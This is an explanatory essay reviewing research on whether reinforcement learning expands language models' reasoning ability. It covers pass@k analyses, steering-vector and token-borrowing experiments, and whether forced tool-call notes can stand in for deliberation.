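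If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens on exactly the problems where a model would need to learn something new. A model with success rate p gets all eight wrong with probability (1 − p)⁸, which is 66% for a success rate of 5% and over 99% for a success rate of 0.1%.

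The success rate on a problem can still change when every attempt at it fails, because the model uses the same weights for every problem and practice on one may help with another. Some training methods also give wrong answers a reward of −1 and don't compare rewards within the group of attempts. The update then makes failed attempts less likely even when none succeeded, but it doesn't indicate a better solution.

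### Measuring reach with pass@k

To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers sample n solutions, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k solutions that contain no correct one.

Suppose that 2 of 64 solutions are correct. For k = 1, the estimate is 1 − 62/64, or about 0.03. For k = 32, the fraction simplifies to (32 × 31)/(64 × 63), or about 0.25, so the estimate is 0.75. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − s)^k, with s set to the observed success rate of 2/64, gives 0.64. Unlike the estimator, which is right on average, this formula gives results that are too low on average.

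When k equals n, the estimate is 1 for any problem with at least one correct solution and 0 for the rest. The right-hand end of a pass@k curve is therefore often just a count of the problems solved at least once, including any solved only by a lucky guess.

Suppose training raises the number of correct solutions to a problem from 2 in 64 to 48 in 64. Pass@1 rises from 0.03 to 0.75, but pass@64 is 1 both before and after. If every problem in a benchmark behaves like this, the base and trained models' pass@k curves start far apart and meet at large k, because training has only made correct solutions more frequent. If training had made new problems solvable, the base model would still fail those problems at large k, and the trained model's curve should stay higher.

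This inference can fail in several ways. Answers to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit a given answer within 256 attempts 23% of the time and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. At large k, a base model can therefore pass on problems that it cannot solve. Real ability can also be missed at any finite k. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@256 of only 2.5%. If the base model already solves 96% of a benchmark within 256 attempts, training has almost no room to show anything new. And because the curves are averages, a model that gains ten problems and loses ten others appears not to have changed.

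### The result that started the dispute

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew these curves for many open models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) to versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern, although the starting model for those was usually a fine-tuned model, not a base model.

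Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level math problems. The table shows the model's percentage scores over the course of that run on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier benchmark.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
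| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came within 150 steps, with almost no drop in pass@256. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on Omni-MATH rose by three points and pass@256 fell by more than four. Long training on the same problems therefore seems to reduce the range of problems the model can solve. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three matched the base model at pass@256 or beat it by a fraction of a point.

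The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one the starting model missed. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

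To check whether models were guessing the answers to math problems, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they excluded one ambiguous case, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The samples are small, but they make it unlikely that the base models mostly guessed.

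*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that training mainly encourages correct reasoning, which a count of correct final answers does not measure. The hand checks only partly address this objection because they tested for just one valid chain of reasoning per problem. A trained model might still reason validly far more often than a base model that reaches the same answers.

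Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model had a curve well above the base model's at every k tested. A network of this size can therefore have weights that do better than the base model at large k, but reinforcement learning did not produce them.

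Some later reports of the same pattern add little evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states flatly that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can solve, citing a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 for Qwen3-14B. The test had only 30 problems, so this is a fall from 20 solved problems to 19.

### Which problems a model gains and loses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked results on individual problems instead of averages. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 competition problems and tested it on 976 others, with 256 attempts at each. The base model solved 711 of these and failed on 265. After training, the model solved 38 of the 265 that the base model had failed on, but no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

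Some of these changes are sampling noise. If a problem's success rate has not changed and the two batches of 256 attempts contain one correct solution between them, that solution has a 50% chance of being in the later batch. A move from zero correct solutions to one is therefore weak evidence of a gain. Five correct solutions would all fall in the later batch only 3% of the time. By this standard, only 3 of the 38 gains are solid, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. Chen and colleagues conclude that training does let a model solve new problems and that larger losses hide these gains. They may be right, but three problems are weak evidence for that conclusion.

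*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) plausibly attributes the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. In its simplified mathematical model, training settles on a common but wrong approach before any sample contains the rare correct one. Chen and colleagues add that most updates don't expand the set of problems the model can solve. If one of eight solutions is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already practically 1. More training on that problem can make the model more consistent, but it also makes its solutions less varied.

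Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems for which all eight solutions were wrong, using a method that makes failed attempts less likely. The trained model's pass@256 exceeded the base model's on the harder benchmarks. However, the model could already solve many of these training problems occasionally, since a problem it solves 5% of the time will usually produce eight wrong solutions. Their refined method, which gives most weight to problems with few successes, mainly avoids falling below the base model. On OlympiadBench, a set of 675 olympiad problems, it matched the base model's 78.5%, while a standard method fell to 68.7%. On the 30 AIME problems from 2025, it solved 19, compared with the base model's 16.

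*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On OlympiadBench, training on hard problems alone raised pass@128 from 68.8% to 69.9%, while training on easy ones lowered it to 66.4%. Extending the hard-problem training from 512 to 2,048 steps lowered overall pass@128 because the model became worse at easier problems, but pass@128 kept rising on problems the base model had never solved. Resampling alone would produce some apparent gain on these problems, since their scores start at zero and can only improve, but it would not produce a steady rise during training. The steady rise is therefore better evidence of new solutions than a single before-and-after comparison.

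### Gains at the edge of competence

Nobody knows exactly what a model such as Qwen saw in pretraining, so it is hard to say whether a solution is new to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small, 100-million-parameter models entirely on synthetic word problems. During pretraining, the models saw only problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The researchers then applied GRPO with 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

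On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range the training problems came from. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern. Within 128 attempts, the base model solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20. Training on the 11-to-14 range raised pass@128 on both of these groups, by up to 42 percentage points. The benefit disappeared when the training problems were too easy or far too hard.

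Gains from reinforcement learning also depended on what pretraining had covered. Zhang and colleagues wrote problems with the same arithmetic in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When simple problems in the new setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to it. With 1%, it did, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. Reinforcement learning taught the model to build longer solutions from operations it already knew, but the model had to learn the basics in pretraining.

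This would explain the conflict with the results on standard benchmarks, because ordinary pretraining data contains a lot of competition mathematics. However, the experiment covers only one kind of problem, and its models have about a seventieth as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B. It shows that, under the right conditions, reinforcement learning can let a model solve problems its base model could not, but it doesn't show how often real training runs meet those conditions.

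### How sharper steps could add up to new solutions

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model could begin to solve longer problems by getting better at the individual steps. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%, even though the model may never have been rewarded for solving the whole problem.

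To test this, they trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, one based on the moves of a Rubik's Cube. They then tested the models on 800 problems that chained two to five operations. The product of the single-step success rates predicted success on the chained problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. They report that training let the models solve some problems they could not solve before, but made them worse at others.

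The five-step example depends heavily on how many attempts the base model is allowed before a problem counts as unsolvable. Wang and colleagues treat a success rate of 0.24% as if 128 attempts would yield nothing, but at least one would succeed 27% of the time, and with 1,024 attempts that rises to 92%. A test with enough attempts would have found the "new" ability in the base model. The argument is much stronger for longer chains. With ten steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from about 6 in a million to nearly 3%, and the base model would need more than 100,000 attempts for an even chance of one success.

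### Moving the boundary with a curriculum

If training works best just beyond what a model can already do, the training problems should get harder as the model improves. Cai and colleagues built a curriculum on this principle for five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 solutions per problem to measure how many attempts the current model needed to solve it. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 problems near or just past its limit, and ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

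Averaged over the five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. That is a large gain for so few teacher solutions. But the teacher supplied the missing approach before reinforcement learning began, so the gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, distillation had already let models solve problems their base models could not. The curriculum result suggests that a little outside help can restart learning when a model would otherwise produce nothing to reward.

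### Elicitation or new capability

On the elicitation reading, the base model can already solve the problems, and training makes it do so more often. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, collected 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered wrongly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29.

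The figure of 29 out of 29 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Du and colleagues classified a problem as wrong based on a single answer, generated by always taking the most probable token. With ordinary sampling, the base model already got these problems right 23.5% of the time on average, so they were poor candidates for showing a new capability. The experiment does show that calling a problem "newly solved" can be misleading when it is based on one attempt. The same study reports a modest but real improvement in reasoning after longer training of a related model. Like other studies of individual tokens and activations, it also examines the network's internals, but that evidence is more relevant to how training changes a model than to which problems the model can solve.

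People who favour the view that reinforcement learning creates new capabilities can reply that "already in the base model" means little without a limit on attempts. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. A solution that appears once in a million attempts is useless in practice, so training that makes it appear in one of every three creates something useful. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this reply, since their models went from almost no successes in 128 attempts to a substantial number.

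Defenders of elicitation can reasonably reply that what looks like a new ability could be an old one made more reliable. In the disputed benchmarks, the base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is few enough to be practical. Even in the account by Wang and colleagues, the base model could already perform every step. Suppose a program could check each step and let the model try each of the five steps up to eight times. A model with a 30% success rate per step would then finish the whole problem about 74% of the time, without any further training.

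Such a program is rarely available, though. A shop that uses a model to decide refund claims has no answer key to pick the one good decision out of 64, so it depends on the model's first answer. Training that makes good reasoning more frequent is therefore useful even if it doesn't let the model solve any new problems.

If the test is whether a model can solve problems its base model could not, the evidence so far favours a difference of degree for small open models on familiar mathematics and programming. On problems that pretraining covered thinly, the controlled experiments show gains that the base model could not match in 128 attempts. Whether that is a difference in kind depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed, so it would help if both sides stated that number in advance. All of these results come from models working without tools, and the results may differ when a model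 can call them.

### Much larger training runs

Most of the evidence comes from models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters and from short training runs. The run in the table above used about 460,000 sampled solutions, and Chen and colleagues used about 1.2 million, on a single machine with four graphics processors. The companies that develop the strongest reasoning models have far more computing power.

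The only direct evidence on a stronger model is a preliminary experiment with Mistral's Magistral Medium, which Yue and colleagues describe in the slides for a conference talk. They describe the model as near the frontier in reasoning at the time and trained purely by reinforcement learning, and they report that their conclusion held for it too. This makes it less likely that the pattern is limited to small models, but the evidence comes from one model from mid-2025.

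More computing power could change the result, because training can only reward solutions that the model samples. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 20 passes with eight solutions each have a 1.6% chance of producing a correct one. With a hundred times as many attempts, the chance is 80%. Learning from that success may then let the model solve related problems that are slightly harder, as happened in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. But in the longer runs on fixed sets of problems, the range of problems the model could solve shrank as training continued, so more computing power would probably need to come with new and harder problems.

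Outsiders cannot easily check what happens at that scale. They would need the versions of the model from just before and just after reinforcement learning, and developers of closed models generally do not offer the earlier one. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems, at 20,000 tokens per attempt, come to more than 600 million tokens. If a frontier model solves a very hard problem, reinforcement learning is not necessarily the reason, because the developer may also have changed the pretraining data, the size of the network and the solutions the model learned to imitate.

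## What does reinforcement learning change in how a model generates its answer?

The number of solved problems shows how much reinforcement learning helps, but not which changes in the model's behaviour produce the gain. Explaining the gain requires knowing whether those changes are new operations or better-timed use of existing ones. Two experiments from 2026 added a small part of a trained model's behaviour to its base model and measured how much of the gain this recovered.

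### How a steering vector works

For each token it processes, each layer of a language model produces an activation, a list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed so far. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations during generation makes a particular behaviour more likely without changing the model's weights.

A simple way to compute a steering vector, for example for backtracking, is to subtract one average from another:

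u = (mean activation in passages with backtracking) − (mean activation across the whole dataset).

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested steering vectors on models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. Adding a vector for backtracking made the models abandon their current approach more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often. A vector for expressing uncertainty similarly increased or decreased how often they expressed it. All of these were already reasoning models, so the experiment did not show whether a base model has a similar vector for backtracking.

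### Steering a base model at the right moments

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for such directions in base models. They collected reasoning models' answers to about 12,000 exam questions, averaged the activations within each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages, rather than starting from a list of behaviours. This small network rebuilds each average from at most three features from a limited set, so each feature corresponds to a common type of sentence. The final versions had 5 to 15 features per model. A language model labelled the features from examples, using names such as "Applying Known Formulas". A person independently labelled 15 of them, and 14 of those labels at least partly matched the language model's.

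To find a steering vector for each feature, the researchers ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and noted where the two models favoured different next tokens. They then adjusted the vectors until adding the right one made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token.

The rebuilt system generates text as follows:

1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token.
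2. If they agree, the system writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder classifies the reasoning model's activation as one type of reasoning step.
4. The system adds the vector for that type to the base model's activation, and the base model produces the token.

The base model produces the text, and a classifier taken from the trained model determines when to steer it and towards which type of step. The table shows how much of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models this steering closed, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models were trained by reinforcement learning directly from base models.

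| Reasoning model | Training | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 95% | 5–7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 81% | 5–9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 62% | 6–7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 68% | 12% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Another model's reasoning | −2% | 12–16% |
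| R1-Distill 8B | Another model's reasoning | −3% | 13–18% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Another model's reasoning | 19% | 13–15% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Another model's reasoning | 20% | 23–24% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 20% | 22–29% |

Steering recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for models trained on another model's reasoning, but this matches their results only if QwQ-32B is included. The average for the four models trained only on another model's reasoning is about 8%.

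The three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models give the fairest comparison because they share a base model. The base model scored 61% on MATH-500, and all three reasoning models scored between 96% and 98%. Steering the base model with the classifier and vectors from the reinforcement-learning pair raised its score to 82%, but using those from either of the other two pairs raised it only to 66%. The comparison is less fair at 1.5 billion parameters, because the distilled model started from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 and the model trained by reinforcement learning started from the general version.

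Venhoff and colleagues infer from this that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform. This fits the training method, since the reward can only reinforce steps that appear in the model's own attempts, whereas imitating another model can introduce unfamiliar ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares solutions written before and after training, and similarly describes the change as a shift in how often a model uses each reasoning strategy.

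Recovery varied widely around the 76% average, however. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, steering recovered 88% and 94% of the gap on school word problems but only 49% to 60% on the two sets of competition problems. A classifier and at most 15 vectors therefore missed much of what these models gained on harder mathematics. The vectors were also optimised with the reasoning model's tokens as the target, so they show what the base model's weights can do when steered, which is more than the model does unaided.

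### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) transferred tokens instead of steering activations. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on competition problems, then ran the base and trained models side by side. Where the two models' most probable next tokens differed, the combined system used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model. The test used 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each.

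| System | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| Base model with the trained model's token at disagreements | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48% | 20.83% |

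The borrowed tokens made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 (95% confidence interval, 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

The combined system takes 4% of its tokens from the trained model. That is about 250 tokens per response, and each one changes the text that the base model continues from. Responses averaged 3,248 tokens for the base model, 6,217 for the combined system and 6,504 for the trained model. The tokens from the trained model therefore nearly doubled the response length, even though the base model still generated most of the text.

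The gain does not come simply from favouring answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. Zhang and colleagues tested this with power sampling, which makes likely responses even more likely. It draws whole responses with probability proportional to p⁴, where p is the base model's probability for the response. This raised the base model's MATH-500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, but its score on the 2022 to 2024 AIME problems stayed at 10.00%.

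The combined system is also relevant to the pass@k dispute. In a larger run, the base model's pass@256 was 61.64%, the trained model's 61.40% and the combined system's 67.50%. The trained model's choices can therefore be part of a system that solves more problems than the trained model does alone. The combined system's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short, with a confidence interval of −0.3 to 10.7 points. Picking one of the two models at random for each whole response gave only 61.45%, so the benefit came from combining them within a response.

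### Why a single opening word helps so much

On the AIME problems, the combined system began every response with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Forcing the base model to begin with that word, with no other help, recovered 35% of the gain.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found an even larger effect on easier problems. When they began each of Olmo-3-7B's answers with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. The reason seems to be that "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the data from a late stage of Olmo's training, before reinforcement learning. The word's meaning hardly matters as long as the model has often seen it before worked reasoning. When the researchers repeated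 a short version of that stage with "chicken" in place of "okay", accuracy on answers beginning with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%.

Olmo was trained on long chains of reasoning before any reinforcement learning, so some of the reasoning ability that reinforcement learning brings out in the base model may be imitation learned in that earlier stage. Llama-3.1-8B may have seen less of this kind of text, and Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for it.

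The effect of "Okay" also depends on its position. Inserting it at the start of the first or second paragraph of Olmo's answer raised accuracy from 38% to between 69% and 71%. Inserting it at the start of any of the next four paragraphs lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

### Why inserting "Wait" does not

In the AIME experiment, the borrowed tokens after the opening added another 5.2 percentage points, more than half of the total gain. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce this benefit. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with about 0.3 for the base model, so Zhang and colleagues tried inserting it wherever the base model started a new section straight after a formula. This cut accuracy to less than half the base model's. When they instead inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable next tokens, accuracy fell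 to 6.25%. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong.

In one AIME problem, a "Wait" from the trained model led to a corrected answer. The problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 satisfy an equation whose solutions fall into two families. The combined system had counted 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other, for a total of 118. The base model's most probable next token would have started a new heading, but the trained model's was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of the check that followed. It found that the pair (0, 0) belonged to both families and corrected the total to 117. The base model alone failed all 16 attempts at this problem, while the combined system succeeded in 10. In another problem, a "Wait" from the trained model introduced a justified doubt about an assumption, but the system kept the assumption and reached a wrong answer.

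Most of the useful changes are also much less noticeable than "Wait". In 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed every time, three-quarters of the changes were ordinary rewording, and only about 2% involved opening or pause words.

The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where such changes belong. A predictor that used only the base model's probabilities and the token's position ranked a strongly changed position above an ordinary one about 97% of the time. Choosing the right token was much harder. When the system wrote the base model's top token at each disagreement, it scored only 1.5 points more than with the opening word alone.

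"When, not how" is therefore slightly too simple. In the steering experiment, too, the trained model determined both when a step occurred and what type it was. When the type was chosen at random instead, recovery in the two pairs tested fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Training seems to add the ability to choose a step that fits the current point in a solution, and that choice depends on everything written so far.

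### Which behaviours help, and recovering from errors

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested whether the behaviours that training teaches a model to use more also predict correct answers. They studied 15,282 responses from 15 reasoning and non-reasoning models, some of which also process images. GPT-4o labelled each response for nine behaviours. The lift of a behaviour is the accuracy of responses that show it minus the accuracy of those that do not.

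| Behaviour | Frequency in reasoning models | Frequency in non-reasoning models | Lift in text-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12 points |
| Testing alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1 point |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −14 points |
| Confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning | 66% (MATH-500) | 68% (MATH-500) | +80 points |

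So the behaviours that became much more common were poor predictors of success, while the best predictor hardly changed in frequency. The 80-point lift is probably too high, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while judging whether a response's confidence was justified. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that GPT-4o rarely labelled the confidence in lucky guesses as justified. Lift also does not measure whether a behaviour causes success or failure, since a model may express doubt because a problem is hard, and it can only correct itself after a mistake.

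Self-correction looks more useful among responses that contained at least one error, where those with self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often than those without it. On MATH-500, reasoning models recovered from errors in 40.8% of such responses and non-reasoning models in 17.8%. When GPT-4o found no errors, both groups were right at least 96% of the time, so much of the reasoning models' advantage on this benchmark comes from recovering from errors. But on LogiQA2, a test of logical arguments, non-reasoning models recovered more often (24.5% against 11.1%) and had higher overall accuracy, partly because they took more shortcuts that worked.

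Supervised fine-tuning may also produce these habits. Of two versions of OLMo-3-7B trained with supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, the one fine-tuned for reasoning corrected itself in 34.5% of responses and the other in 1.0%.

To recover from an error, a model has to notice it and then repair it. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested these abilities separately in four non-reasoning models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models solved mathematics problems and stated their confidence after every step. Their average confidence at the first wrong step was still at least 95%, so they rarely noticed the error. Theron then cut the solutions off at that step, changed the stated confidence to either 10% or 95%, and let the models continue. The prompt told them to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence fell below 50%. Phi-4 reached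 the correct answer 38.5% of the time when the stated confidence was 10%, compared with 3.5% when it was 95%. Llama-3.1-8B reached it 32.5% of the time at the lower confidence and 16.6% at the higher, while Mistral-7B improved only from 6.9% to 9.4% when the confidence was lowered.

At least some non-reasoning models can therefore repair mistakes that they do not notice. But false alarms are costly. When Theron attached the same low confidence to correct steps, Llama's accuracy fell by 22.8 points. If G is the gain from a justified warning and L the loss from a false one, warnings help on average only if the share of justified ones exceeds

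L / (G + L).

For Llama, with G = 15.9 and L = 22.8, at least 59% of warnings must be right. The threshold is 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and 81% for Mistral.

Training on mistakes can also teach a model to correct itself, though the source of the mistakes seems to matter. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that supervised training on artificially inserted errors did not teach models to correct themselves. In *Reflective Recovery* (2026), distilled models that learned to recover from their own errors did better than those that imitated correct answers. Reinforcement learning provides this practice automatically because the model trains on its own attempts, including those in which it makes a mistake and recovers.

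### What an outside program could take over

If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, an outside program that forces those operations could in principle have part of the same effect. The opening word is the clearest case, since a program can supply "Alright" without using a trained model. Theron's warnings show that an outside signal can also trigger repairs, but the experiment depended on knowing where the errors were. Claude Opus 5.5 had located them with access to the correct solution, which a program in everyday use would not have.

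Forcing a model to perform a reasoning operation should work best where the same check is useful every time. Before refusing a refund for the earphones, a model needs to look for an exception that applies, and a program can require that step for every claim. In competition problems, one solution might need a check for overlapping cases and the next a check for a hidden assumption, so a fixed rule is likely to interrupt good reasoning as often as it catches a mistake. Tools that prompt for particular reasoning operations have the same problem unless the model can choose when to use them.

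The two rebuilt systems show where the gain occurs, but both consult the trained model at every step, so neither shows that a program can make these choices without it. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes a base model only at points of high uncertainty, using the model's own attempts, and matches or beats reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks. That makes reinforcement learning look less essential, but the method still changes the weights, so it does not show that an untrained model with a tool would do as well.

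### Which reasoning models the evidence covers

The evidence for the "when, not how" account is strongest for small models trained by reinforcement learning alone. The largest model in the steering experiment had 32 billion parameters, and the detailed tests of "Alright" and "Wait" used a single model with 4 billion. Both experiments covered only mathematics and limited responses to 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, far fewer than current reasoning models may write. They therefore provide little evidence about keeping a long investigation focused on its goal.

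Many reasoning models combine reinforcement learning with other training. K2-Think's developers, for example, used supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B had a similar two-stage training, and its steering results resembled those of the distilled models. For such models, the evidence is more compatible with training having taught new operations, although Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right vectors.

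Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards its R1-distilled version recovered none of the performance gap between the two models. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) replaced about 20% of the same base model's tokens with the distilled model's and recovered about 91% of the gap in pass@8. The benchmarks and measures differ, but a token from the distilled model can supply a step that the base model would not have produced, whereas a steering vector can only draw on what the base model's weights can already do. An outside program that only prompts the model for a step has the same limitation as the vector.

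## Can a forced tool call stand in for deliberation?

A program that requires a note before every answer gives a model very little help. It adds no facts and no hints, only a place to write and a rule that the model must write there first. The argument that this is enough to stand in for deliberation runs as follows:

1. Deliberation works by writing text that changes what the model writes later.
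2. The free-text argument of a tool call is text of this kind.
3. A forced call with enough room therefore gives a model the same opportunity to deliberate as a reasoning channel does.
4. A model that has this opportunity will write something useful.
5. A forced call can therefore stand in for deliberation.

The first premise shortens the functional definition. A forced note partly meets that definition, since the model can revise the note and decide when to end it, but cannot skip it. The scratchpad tool in *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), a study of coding agents, illustrates the second premise because it only accepts text that the agent could have written in its ordinary reasoning. The third statement follows from these two. The complexity results also support it, because they show that a model with suitable weights can do the same computation in a scratchpad as in a chain of thought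 of equal length.

The fourth premise is the weak one. Before deciding the earphone claim, a model could write, "The customer wants a refund, so I should apply the policy carefully." The program would accept this note, but it would not make the decision easier. The model's weights determine whether it writes that sentence or compares nine days with 14, and the tool call does not change them. Reinforcement learning gives a reasoning model a lot of practice at writing useful notes. A non-reasoning model may never have received a reward that depended on what it wrote in a scratchpad.

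Even current reasoning models can do worse when given extra room to write. In *TextCraft* (2026), a benchmark based on a strategy game, each of 18 models played ten games against a copy of itself. One copy had a private scratchpad of up to 2,000 characters, which it could rewrite during the game and saw again at every later turn. The copies with a scratchpad won 61 games, lost 114 and drew five, and only three of the 18 models did better with one than without. Both copies had the same reasoning setting, so the scratchpad was the only difference. It served more as a memory between turns than as a place to weigh a single decision, so the result is weak evidence about forced notes, though it does suggest that room to write can be harmful.

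### Forced and optional calls

An optional tool call tests whether a model can recognise when a note would help and then write a useful one, while a forced call tests only whether it can write a useful note. Forcing the call can help a model that would otherwise answer too soon, but it also makes the model write notes it doesn't need, which can lead it away from an answer it would have got right.

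Most of the evidence concerns optional calls. Claude can choose not to use Anthropic's "think" tool, and the instructions in the best-known experiment on non-reasoning models let them decide when to call a tool. Success with optional calls does not show that forced calls would work. In the experiments on borrowed tokens, much of the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on choosing the right step for each point in a solution, and inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made answers worse. Forcing a call before every step is also a fixed rule, though a milder one, because the model still chooses what to write.

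### Reasoning models with native reasoning switched off

The most encouraging results come from models that already had reasoning training. Switching off native reasoning leaves that training in the weights and may not even stop the reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models that keep thinking when told not to, compares six settings, from native reasoning switched on to an answer that already begins "The answer is", which leaves the model only the result to fill in. In between, a model with native reasoning switched off but no other restriction can still work through a problem in its visible answer. If a scratchpad restores such a model's accuracy, this shows that trained reasoning can move to another channel, but not that the training was unnecessary.

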